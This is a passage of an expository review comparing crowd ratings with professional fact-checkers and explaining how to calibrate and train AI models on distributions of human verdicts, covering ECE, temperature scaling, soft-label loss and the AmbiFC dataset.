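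$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.62}{3}} \approx 0.86$$

The ratings from the crowd of eight then correlate at about 0.50 with those of a single fact-checker, and the ratings from the crowd of 22 at about 0.57. That is impressive for people who read two or three lines, but a little below what a second fact-checker would achieve. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, still cites the stronger claim that small crowds can match fact-checkers.

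Allen and colleagues also tested how well the crowd's average rating separated true articles from the rest, treating the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the crowd rates a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen one that is not true. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. With 26 raters, the AUC was 0.86 when they saw the publisher and 0.83 when they did not. It was 0.90 to 0.92 on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 0.74 to 0.78 on the others. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a two-to-one verdict may be wrong.

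Individual raters often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook chose the articles, but their crowds did even better on headlines picked by researchers, so Facebook's set was probably not unusually easy.

### Letting raters look things up

In a study from the same year, Godel and colleagues found that crowds did worse than a single journalist. Their raters judged popular articles soon after publication, and their analysis left out articles from mainstream liberal and conservative sites, which probably removed many easy cases. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues took 368 articles from both projects and varied how much evidence raters used.

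Resnick and colleagues tested how well crowds and journalists could predict one further journalist's ratings of how misleading articles were. They used three crowd groups. The first opened each article and rated it. The second also had to search for evidence and submit the best link, and the third chose among the links that the second had found. Each group supplied 54 ratings per article, with equal numbers from liberals, moderates and conservatives. Four journalists did their own searches and rated the same articles.

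| | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 16 | more than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals and conservatives | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

In a fair comparison here, eight raters who did no research matched one journalist. But they had opened the full article and passed two quizzes, one on the instructions and one on politics. More people also dropped out of the search task during recruitment, so those who stayed may have been more diligent than the raters in the other groups.

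Raters who chose among shared links agreed with one another more than raters who searched for themselves, but large crowds of the shared-link raters were worse at predicting the journalists' ratings. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led people to make the same errors. If so, a narrower distribution of ratings can be a sign of worse evidence.

### Conflicting results on politicians' statements

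*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) used the same 180 American and Australian political statements as Roitero and colleagues, again with ten workers per statement. Workers scored each statement's overall truthfulness and the seven qualities described in *In Crowd Veritas*, such as precision and completeness. They hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.02 and 0.08. They also tended to accept false statements. Combining the seven scores barely improved predictions of the experts' verdicts.

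La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), in *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, tested whether such crowds could do better. They repeated the task with 120 new statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, again with ten workers per statement, and compared the results with those of Soprano and colleagues and of a follow-up by Draws and colleagues. Accuracy means how often the crowd's average rating fell on the same side of the true–false divide as the experts' rating. A coin toss would score 50% on the new statements.

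| | Two earlier studies | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | Amazon Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
| Age of the statements | 2007 to 2015 | 2022 |
| Statements per rater | 11 | 8 |
| Scale | five levels, from "completely disagree" to "completely agree" | PolitiFact's own six levels |
| Layout | everything on one screen | five steps in sequence |
| Accuracy | 57% and 58% | 82% |

Since everything changed at once, the rerun cannot show which change mattered, but some explanations are less likely than others. The pooling rule was probably not responsible, because the mean, median and most common rating had similar error rates in the rerun. The number of levels is also an unlikely cause, since Roitero and colleagues had found similar agreement with experts on all three of their scales. The recruitment site cannot be the whole explanation, because La Barbera and colleagues cite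 an earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk, also with PolitiFact statements, that reached 84%.

That leaves the length and layout of the task and the age of the statements. Old statements are harder to research, partly because many links in PolitiFact's articles no longer work. With recent statements, raters could have found news reports that repeated PolitiFact's verdict, even though the original task's search engine hid PolitiFact's site. La Barbera and colleagues cite a study in which crowds often relied on existing professional work, and a crowd that does this will agree with the experts without adding evidence of its own.

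### How often fact-checkers contradict one another

Published fact-checks seem to agree much more than Allen and colleagues' three freelancers did. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) matched 749 claims checked by the website Snopes with claims checked by PolitiFact. The ratings differed for 228 of them (30.4%), which Lee and colleagues then read and sorted by cause.

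| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "satire" | 98 |
| The two sites focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were not quite the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The one contradiction was between Snopes and PolitiFact, over whether the politician Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. Carson had written "anyone", which Snopes took to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took to include all Americans.

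This is good evidence that the two sites rarely accept opposite facts, but weaker evidence that their labels are interchangeable in a dataset. In one of the 59 cases, both sites knew that members of Congress had not received a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" over "false" because the members' office budgets had grown. Someone who trains a model on the labels alone would not have that explanation for the difference.

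*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in checks of Donald Trump's statements by PolitiFact and The Washington Post. The two almost never disagreed about whether a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was correlated at only 0.45. The Post's scores for statements that PolitiFact called half true were almost random. But the Post's database contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, and 22.6% of the statements PolitiFact had rated half true or worse were missing from it. The database doesn't show how many of these the Post had never examined and how many it would have accepted.

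Fact-checking organisations also choose what to check. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that only one statement in ten had been examined by both PolitiFact and the Post. Such organisations can avoid claims they cannot settle, while the three freelancers had to rate whatever Facebook's algorithms supplied. This may explain much of the gap between the freelancers, who were unanimous 49.3% of the time, and Snopes and PolitiFact, which agreed almost every time.

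Fact-checkers' published verdicts are not independent of one another. When PolitiFact rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a COVID-19 vaccine, it cited an article that Snopes had published three days earlier. A single verdict also often combines several people's opinions. At the Australian broadcaster ABC, a researcher consults outside experts, the chief fact-checker reviews the result, and the team discusses the verdict. An "expert label" in a dataset therefore often pools several judgments without recording any dissent. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) reports that Twitter users who replied to a post with links to professional fact-checks agreed with the majority verdict 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for contributors to Twitter's Community Notes programme. Some of that difference may arise because several replies link to the same article.

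### What agreement with fact-checkers proves

Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as a sum:

$$\text{judgment} = \text{truth} + \text{group offset} + \text{rater noise}$$

The group offset is the error that a group, such as journalists or liberal raters, makes on average about an article. A larger crowd reduces the noise but not the offset. If a crowd and a panel of journalists share an offset, both can be wrong even when they agree perfectly.

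In Resnick and colleagues' study, among raters who did no research, a group of four liberals predicted a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist could, but a group of 18 conservatives did not. Resnick and colleagues say their data cannot show whether journalists and liberals share a bias or the liberal raters were better informed about these articles. Searching for evidence brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer to each other and to the journalists' ratings. The most natural explanation is that evidence moved everyone towards the truth, although people who use the same search engines may also pick up the same mistakes.

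Agreement also depends on which experts the crowd is compared with. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, had three journalists, three scientists and two crowds rate the credibility of 50 articles on climate and the environment. Averages of 15 crowd raters correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists but only 0.72 with the scientists, and adding more raters did not help. In their written reasons, the journalists stressed the publication's reputation, while the scientists stressed accuracy and evidence. Reputation is easier for an untrained reader to judge, which may be why the crowds agreed more with the journalists. A developer who validated crowd ratings of coffee claims against journalists alone might never notice that the ratings measured the newspaper's reputation.

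Experts also make ordinary mistakes. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news reporting, human experts and an AI judge both labelled claims as true or false. Fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or had found a meaningful ambiguity. One of these claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, but some remained. An AI system could therefore help people find labels to recheck. Showing its verdict to every rater before they rate a claim is riskier, because it could lead them all to the same error, as the shared links may have done.

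High agreement with fact-checkers is good evidence that a crowd can substitute for them on similar material. It is evidence that the crowd's ratings are accurate only to the extent that the fact-checkers' verdicts are reliable, and those verdicts are most reliable for plain falsehoods and least reliable for half-truths.

### Whether a divided crowd points to divided experts

If disagreement among lay raters predicted disagreement among experts, cheap crowd ratings could show which claims need several expert opinions. Bhuiyan and colleagues provide the most direct test. They compared two crowds, one of freelancers and one of students, and found that the standard deviation of the crowd's ratings rose with the gap between journalists' and scientists' average ratings. The increase was almost linear for the freelancers, but the students' standard deviation fell where the two expert groups were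 furthest apart.

Part of this relationship may be an artefact of the scale. Checco, Roitero and colleagues (2017), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, point out that ratings spread out more when they centre on the middle of a scale, because there is room on both sides. On Bhuiyan and colleagues' scale from 1 to 5, ratings with a mean of 3 can have a standard deviation of up to 2, but with a mean of 4.6 the limit is 1.2. Two expert averages also have less room to differ near the ends of the scale. Articles of middling credibility could therefore produce both widely spread crowd ratings and large gaps between expert averages, even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

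A simple correction for credences is to divide their variance by $m(1-m)$, the largest value the variance can take when the mean is $m$. Panel C's variance of 0.06 is a quarter of its maximum, while panel B's variance of 0.24 equals its maximum. A fair test would compare this fraction with expert disagreement across many claims.

Even a corrected figure would miss some cases. Climate change divides the public far more than it divides scientists, so a representative crowd could split on claims that experts almost all agree on. When crowd workers barely agree beyond chance, as in Soprano and colleagues' study, most of the spread in their ratings is probably noise. It is reasonable to use the spread of crowd ratings to decide which claims to send to experts first, but finding out where experts differ requires asking more than one expert about each claim.

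## Two meanings of calibration when people disagree

When an AI model assigns a probability to a contested claim, a developer can check that probability against the facts or against people's verdicts. Researchers use "calibration" for both checks, although a model can pass one and fail the other.

A model is calibrated to the truth if its probabilities match how often claims are true. Of the claims it rates at 0.7, 70% should be true. If $f(x)$ is the model's probability for claim $x$, this means

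$$P(x \text{ is true} \mid f(x) = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q$$

A model is calibrated to people if its probability for each claim equals $\pi(x)$, the share of a chosen population that would call the claim true:

$$f(x) = \pi(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that common explanations of calibration fit both meanings. For example, if events given a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time, the "event" could be that the model's answer is right or that a person picks that answer.

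In the invented panel, 60% affirmed the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A model that gives the claim 0.60 matches the panel, while a model that gives it 0.02 is 58 percentage points off. One claim can't show whether a model is calibrated to the truth, so suppose this one belongs to a set of 100 claims that each name a famous city as a capital. People affirm each claim 60% of the time, but only two of the claims are true. If the first model gives every claim 0.60 and the second gives every claim 0.02, the second is perfectly calibrated to the truth and the first is badly miscalibrated.

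Calibration to the truth is a property of groups of claims, so a model can easily achieve it and still be useless. Half of the 1,200 trivia claims in Stinson and colleagues' study were true, so a model that answered 0.5 every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Calibration to people is stricter because it applies to each claim separately, but checking it requires several raters per claim.

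### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The model's confidence is the probability of the answer it favours. We sort the model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of correct answers, and average the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

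$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model's answers fall into two bins. The first has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 80% of them are correct. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 65% of them are correct. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

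Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and one image classifier with 110 layers reached 16.5%. These networks were mostly overconfident. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training, since a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

Computing ECE requires a correct answer for each item, and when raters disagree, researchers usually use the majority label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed why this fails in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. Suppose raters divide 60/40 on every item, and a model correctly reports 60/40 every time. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% while its confidence is 60%. Its ECE is $|1 - 0.6| = 0.4$, a very poor score. A model that assigned 100% to the majority answer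 on every item would get a perfect score of 0.

The same thing happens with real ratings. On one part of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 raters per item, an exact copy of the raters' distribution had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model that made many mistakes. With majority labels as the answer key, ECE therefore measures how well a model's confidence predicts the winner of a vote, not how well the model is calibrated to the truth or to people. ECE remains a reasonable measure for claims whose truth someone has established independently.

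### Three measures that use the whole distribution

To replace ECE, Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the model with the raters item by item. Let $f_c(x)$ be the model's probability for answer $c$ on item $x$, and $\bar\pi_c(x)$ the share of raters who chose $c$. The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |f_c(x) - \bar\pi_c(x)|$$

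The ranking score is the fraction of the $N$ items on which the model puts the answers in the same order as the raters do:

$$\mathrm{RankCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl[\text{order of } f(x_n) = \text{order of } \bar\pi(x_n)\bigr]$$

The square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is correct and 0 otherwise. The entropy error compares how undecided the model is with how divided the raters are:

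$$\mathrm{EntCE}(x) = H(f(x)) - H(\bar\pi(x)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

A negative entropy error means the model is more certain than it should be, given how divided the raters are. In this invented example, two models rate a claim on which raters chose among three answers.

| | "True" | "False" | "Can't tell" | Distribution error | Same order | Entropy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
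| Raters | 60% | 30% | 10% | | | |
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.30 | yes | −0.74 bits |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | no | 0 |

Model 2 has a perfect entropy score even though it confuses "false" with "can't tell". Only the distribution error detects every kind of mismatch, so it is the most useful of the three.

Measuring distribution error requires many raters per item. If only one person rates each item, the error is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that person's answer. On items that divide people 60/40, a model would then get a lower average error by always assigning 100% to the majority answer (0.40) than by correctly reporting 60/40 (0.48). Squared differences avoid this problem. The section "Testing AI systems against human distributions" compares such measures further.

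### Temperature scaling

The most common cure for overconfidence is temperature scaling. Before a neural network gives probabilities, it computes a score $z_c$ for each answer. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, the temperature $T$, before converting them:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme. For a true-or-false claim, the method divides the log odds by $T$, like the correction for pooled ratings with $b = 0$. A temperature of 2 turns 0.95 into 0.81. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the model's accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the highest probability to the labels of items set aside for this purpose. For Guo and colleagues' 110-layer classifier, adjusting this one number reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

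Temperature scaling appears much less effective when a model's probabilities are compared with people's judgments. Baan and colleagues (2022) applied a temperature of 2 to RoBERTa, choosing that value on the test items themselves to give the method its best chance.

| | Before | After | Exact copy of the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority label | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
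| Average distribution error | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The ECE fell by almost four fifths, but the distribution error fell by only about a sixth. The model made fewer very bad errors, but it also matched the raters closely on fewer items. On average, it went from too certain to too uncertain. Predictions based on a random 20 of the 100 votes came far closer to the full distribution than either version of the model did.

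### Why majority labels give the wrong temperature

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that majority labels bias the temperature downwards. Their proof considers a group of ambiguous items on which a share $q$ of raters, less than 100%, chose the majority answer, and assumes that the model also favours that answer, giving it a probability above $q$.

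1. If the developer fits $T$ to majority labels, every item in the group counts as a correct answer. Lowering $T$ always raises the probability of that answer, so these items pull $T$ down.
2. If the developer fits $T$ to the raters' distribution, the best probability for the majority answer is about $q$. The model's probability is higher than that, so the same items pull $T$ up.
3. Fitting to majority labels therefore gives a lower temperature than fitting to the raters, and leaves the model more confident than the raters' division justifies.

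For example, suppose a model gives the majority answer 0.9 on a set of claims that all divide people 60/40. Fitting the temperature to the raters' answers gives about 5.4, which turns 0.9 into 0.6. Fitting it to majority labels pushes the temperature towards 0 and the model's probability towards 1. In a real dataset, the model's mistakes on other items stop the temperature from falling that far. For one image classifier, Tao and colleagues got a temperature of 2.03 from majority labels and 3.18 from the raters' distributions.

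The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. A second proof shows that the error grows with disagreement among raters if the model is about equally confident on clear and ambiguous items. The error did grow with disagreement in the three cases that Tao and colleagues plotted.

They then measured the bias on four datasets, with two models for each. Their measure is an ECE that treats a randomly chosen rater's verdict as the correct answer. They call this verdict the "true label", which is misleading because the verdict can be false.

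| Dataset | Raters per item | Temperature fitted to majority labels | Temperature fitted to raters | Flexible correction fitted to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | about 51 | 4.3%, 4.5% | 1.5%, 0.9% | 1.3%, 0.7% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 100 | 10.6%, 11.6% | 3.2%, 3.5% | 2.6%, 3.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 9 artificial | 18.7%, 17.0% | 9.8%, 7.1% | 8.4%, 6.3% |
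| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 5 artificial | 22.3%, 24.7% | 5.1%, 3.3% | 3.9%, 3.2% |

The last column comes from Dirichlet calibration, which mixes the scores of all the answers instead of dividing them by one number. Fitted to the raters, it reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, and by 71% to 84% on the two datasets with real raters. For the skin images, Tao and colleagues generated artificial raters whose mistakes depended only on the diagnosis and not on how the image looked, so those results are weaker evidence about real dermatologists.

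The choice of labels mattered much more than the choice of correction method. Plain temperature scaling achieved most of the same gain when fitted to the raters' labels. When Tao and colleagues fitted the flexible correction to majority labels instead, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight cases.

Developers don't need many raters per item to benefit. Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen rater's verdict per item gave almost the same error as using the full distribution, because the errors of single verdicts average out over thousands of items. If only majority labels exist, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them. The developer calculates the average probability the model gives to answers other than the majority one, subtracts that amount from each label and spreads it evenly over all the answers. This reduced the error by 9% to 77%. The reduction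 was smallest for a model whose uncertainty greatly overstated how much the raters disagreed.

Their measure also has a weakness, because it still averages over groups of items. Suppose half of the items divide raters 90/10 and half divide them 50/50, and a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to its top answer on every item. That answer matches a random rater's 70% of the time overall, so the model gets a perfect score, even though its probability is 20 points off on every item.

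### How large the remaining error is

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the error on each item with the Brier score, here the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the raters' shares. Dogah tested three image models on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. For each of these nine combinations, Dogah fitted one temperature to hard labels and another to the raters' distributions on half of the test items, then compared the two on the other half.

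The temperature fitted to raters did better in all nine cases and was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high as the other temperature. The gap in Brier score was tiny for images (0.002 to 0.003) but larger for language (0.045 to 0.134). For example, the score of BERT-base, a medium-sized language model, fell from 0.206 to 0.156 on one part of ChaosNLI. Isotonic regression, a correction that can follow any rising curve, left similar gaps.

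It is unsurprising that the gap was always positive, because Dogah chose the second temperature to minimise the score used in the comparison. The main finding is the size of the gap, which may be overstated for language because Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different items, and those in ChaosNLI are unusually contested. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting both on the same items. Dogah's models were also small, and on one part of ChaosNLI they matched the majority label only 50% to 53% of the time. As model size increased, the gap shrank on that part but grew on the other part and for images, so it is unclear how large it would be for much larger models.

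Correcting a model with majority labels is still far better than not correcting it. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 abusive Instagram comments that five people had each rated for severity. All five agreed on only 4.1% of them. The uncorrected model had a Brier score of 0.294, and no model could be expected to get below about 0.069, because five ratings are only a sample of opinion. Temperature scaling with majority labels closed 50% of that gap, and a flexible correction fitted to the raters' distributions closed 67%. On a dataset about irony, both methods closed 63% of the gap. On one about abuse of chatbots, temperature scaling with majority labels closed 27% and the flexible correction closed 22%.

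These results are compatible with Tao and colleagues' large percentages, which apply only to the error left after ordinary temperature scaling. For one of their models on ChaosNLI, the error was 27.8% before any correction, 10.6% after correction with majority labels and 3.2% after correction with raters' labels. Correcting with majority labels removed more error than switching to raters' labels did, but on CIFAR-10H the switch removed more.

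None of these corrections shows which items people disagree about. When Bisharat and colleagues used the model's uncertainty to pick out contested comments, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing, and calibration did not improve it. For true-or-false claims, temperature scaling cannot improve it, because dividing all the log odds by the same number leaves the claims in the same order from most to least certain.

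### Whether a 60% vote share means a 60% chance of being right

Vote shares can also be calibrated to the truth. If they are, and 60% of raters choose an answer on each of 20 questions, that answer should be right on 12 of them. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked this on 39 datasets with both individual ratings and reference answers. They compared vote shares with three pooling methods that estimate how reliable each rater is: the Dawid–Skene model; GLAD, which also estimates how hard each item is; and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on artificial data.

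| Average ECE over 39 datasets | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 12.0% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| GLAD | 13.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| CrowdFM | 12.5% | 4.3% | 4.6% |

Vote shares were underconfident (an answer with 60% of the votes was typically right more than 60% of the time), while the other three methods were overconfident. Stinson and colleagues found a similar contrast between averages and reliability models in their trivia study.

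Singer and colleagues also prove that if raters make independent mistakes, vote shares become calibrated as the crowd grows only if the average rater is almost always right. This is because of the "wisdom of the crowd" effect: the majority's answer can be far more reliable than its vote share suggests. The proof does not cover shared mistakes like the one about Sydney.

An ideal Bayesian method is perfectly calibrated, but only if its assumptions about the raters are correct. The Dawid–Skene model's overconfidence probably comes from errors that raters share.

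The last column of the table shows Singer and colleagues' own remedy. They average each method's probabilities with the vote shares and the Dawid–Skene probabilities, so that the opposite errors partly cancel, and then apply temperature scaling. This helped vote shares but was slightly worse than temperature scaling alone for the other three methods. It worked best on the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and ten raters per item, where it cut the error of vote shares from 12.3% to 1.9%.

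Both remedies need items with known answers. Temperature scaling, like the correction for pooled ratings, can't help when the majority is wrong. Some of the datasets are about topics such as toxicity, where the reference answer is itself somebody's judgment. For those datasets, the figures measure agreement with a chosen authority more than calibration to the truth.

### Choosing a target

Someone who asks whether moderate coffee drinking lengthens life needs a probability calibrated to the truth. Because the coffee claim is unsettled, the developer has to calibrate the model on medical claims that later research has settled, and hope that unsettled claims are similar. Fitting the model to public opinion about coffee would be easier, but its output would then estimate how many people believe the claim rather than how likely the claim is to be true.

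Calibration to people suits questions about people, such as how many users will find a comment insulting. The developer then needs ratings from those users. One randomly chosen rater per comment is enough to fit a temperature, but checking individual predictions requires many raters for each comment. Fitting to majority labels makes sense for predicting the outcome of a vote, such as a decision by a panel of moderators.

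Deciding which comments a human should review is a separate task. When Bisharat and colleagues' model skipped the 30% of comments it was least confident about, it matched the majority label on 77.0% of the rest. Adding exact knowledge of how raters had split raised this only to 77.2%. The researchers therefore recommend using the model's confidence to select comments for review and showing moderators the predicted distribution, though they did not test whether seeing the distribution improves moderators' decisions.

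One set of probabilities cannot serve both purposes. If a model gives every answer the same probability, it may be predicting that people will divide evenly, or it may lack the information to favor any answer. In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities for how people would answer and estimating the chance of a model error separately. For a contested factual claim, a reader most needs the probability that it is true and the share of people who believe it. For the Sydney claim, a good model would give 0.02 for the first and 0.60 for the second, and label each number.

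## Training models on distributions of human verdicts

Calibration adjusts a model after training. If several raters have judged each claim, a developer can also train the model on the whole distribution of their verdicts instead of a single label.

### The soft-label loss

Training gradually lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the stored label a low probability. With $\bar\pi_c$ again standing for the share of raters who chose answer $c$, and $f_c$ for the model's probability for it, the soft-label cross-entropy loss for one item is

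$$L(f) = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c \log f_c$$

With a hard label, the majority's answer $c$ has a share of 1 and the others have 0, so the loss is $-\log f_c$. The table compares the two losses for a claim that 60% of raters call true.

| Model's probability for "true" | Loss with the hard label "true" | Loss with the soft label 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
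| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty, while the soft-label loss is lowest at 0.60. To see why this holds for any distribution, we can split the loss into two parts:

$$L(f) = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c \log \bar\pi_c + \sum_c \bar\pi_c \log \frac{\bar\pi_c}{f_c}$$

The first part is the entropy of the raters' distribution, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the raters' shares. Since $\log x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$,

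$$-\mathrm{KL} = \sum_c \bar\pi_c \log \frac{f_c}{\bar\pi_c} \le \sum_c \bar\pi_c \left(\frac{f_c}{\bar\pi_c} - 1\right) = \sum_c f_c - \sum_c \bar\pi_c = 0$$

The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is 0 only if $f_c = \bar\pi_c$ for every answer. (If nobody chose a particular answer, we leave it out of the sums, and the conclusion is the same.) So the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the human distribution exactly.

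The slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for answer $c$ is $f_c - \bar\pi_c$. With a soft label, the slope reaches zero when the two match, but with a hard label it never does, because the model's probability can approach 1 without reaching it. This is one cause of the overconfidence that temperature scaling is used to correct after training.

Training on the soft label is also the same as training on every rater's verdict separately. If rater $i$ gives verdict $y_i$, and $n_c$ of the $n$ raters choose answer $c$, then

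$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_{y_i} = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n} \log f_c = -\sum_c \bar\pi_c \log f_c$$

On a claim with $n$ raters, each rater contributes $1/n$ of the loss, so a careless rater counts as much as a careful one. If a developer trains on the separate verdicts, a claim with 50 raters gets ten times the weight of a claim with five, unless the developer divides each claim's total loss by its number of raters.

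The same algebra applies to credences, but here training discards the spread among raters. If the target for rater $i$ is a credence $r_i$, the average loss is $-m \log f - (1-m)\log(1-f)$, which depends on the credences only through their mean $m$. Panels A, B and C from the coffee example would all train the model towards 0.6. A developer who wants the model to learn the spread has to change what it predicts. For example, the model could assign probabilities to eleven possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the share of raters at each value as the soft label.

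Nothing in the derivation concerns whether the raters are right, so a model trained on the Sydney panel would learn its mistake too.

### AmbiFC: 10,722 claims and their evidence

*AMBIFC* (Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test on anything like contested claims. Crowd workers produced its 10,722 claims by rewriting yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Other workers then read passages of up to 20 sentences from Wikipedia pages and judged whether each passage, and each sentence in it, supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral.

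Two raters read each passage, and if either found evidence in it, three more raters read it. Raters could mark a verdict as uncertain, or mark a neutral passage as relevant. If any rater used either mark, the pair of claim and passage went into the uncertain subset, which contains 26,680 of the 51,369 pairs. In 21.6% of these, at least one rater chose "supports" and another "refutes", compared with 11.3% of pairs in the rest of the dataset that had five or more raters. Outright carelessness was probably not the main cause of this disagreement, since Glockner and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 of the rating tasks and corrected only 3.2% of them.

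One of the claims is "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK." According to the passage, the coins match British ones in weight, size and metal but not in design, and they occasionally turn up in circulation across Britain. The word "can" may mean that people manage to spend the coins or that the law allows it, and the passage has no direct statement about the law. Of seven raters, one chose "supports", four "neutral" and two "refutes", so the soft label is 14% "supports", 57% "neutral" and 29% "refutes". A model that gives "neutral" 0.90 and each of the others 0.05 has a soft-label loss of 1.34, compared with a minimum of 0.96. With the majority's hard label, its loss would be only 0.11, and training would push it further towards "neutral".

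The raters judged what a passage shows, not whether the claim is true. The 57% for "neutral" means that four of seven people thought this passage did not settle the claim, though another passage might. About two thirds of the claims appear in both subsets with different passages, so raters' uncertainty often comes from the passage rather than the claim.

To find out why raters disagreed, a linguist on the team classified 384 items by the kind of inference readers had to make. The last column gives the estimated change in agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) when an item required that inference.

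| Cause | Claim | Source of the difficulty | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK" | two meanings of "can" | −0.65 |
| Missing detail | "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" | the passage covers only Britain, where it is legal | −0.61 |
| Likely but unstated conclusion | "It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth" | the passage states only that most adults have four | −0.56 |
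| Presupposition | "The Queen Anne's Revenge was a real ship" | the passage reports cannons recovered from it | −0.38 |
| Implication | "Red eared sliders can live in the ocean" | the passage mentions turtles wintering in ponds and lakes | −0.30 |
| Unclear reference | "Steve Carell will appear on the office season 9" | the "series finale" may or may not belong to season 9 | −0.30 |

Like "Cars drive on the left", the skunk claim doesn't specify a country, and naming one would probably remove most of the disagreement. Together with text length and words such as "not" and "all", these causes accounted for about 37% of the variation in agreement. Glockner and colleagues conclude that disagreement in their data reflects ambiguity rather than noise. That seems right for a good part of the disagreement, but their analysis leaves most of the variation unexplained.

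They also found that raters who reached different verdicts had often relied on different sentences. On passages that drew differing verdicts, agreement about which sentences counted as evidence was 0.26 among all raters, but 0.57 among those who gave the same verdict. The sentence ratings therefore show, as a vote share cannot, that some of the disagreement came from giving weight to different evidence.

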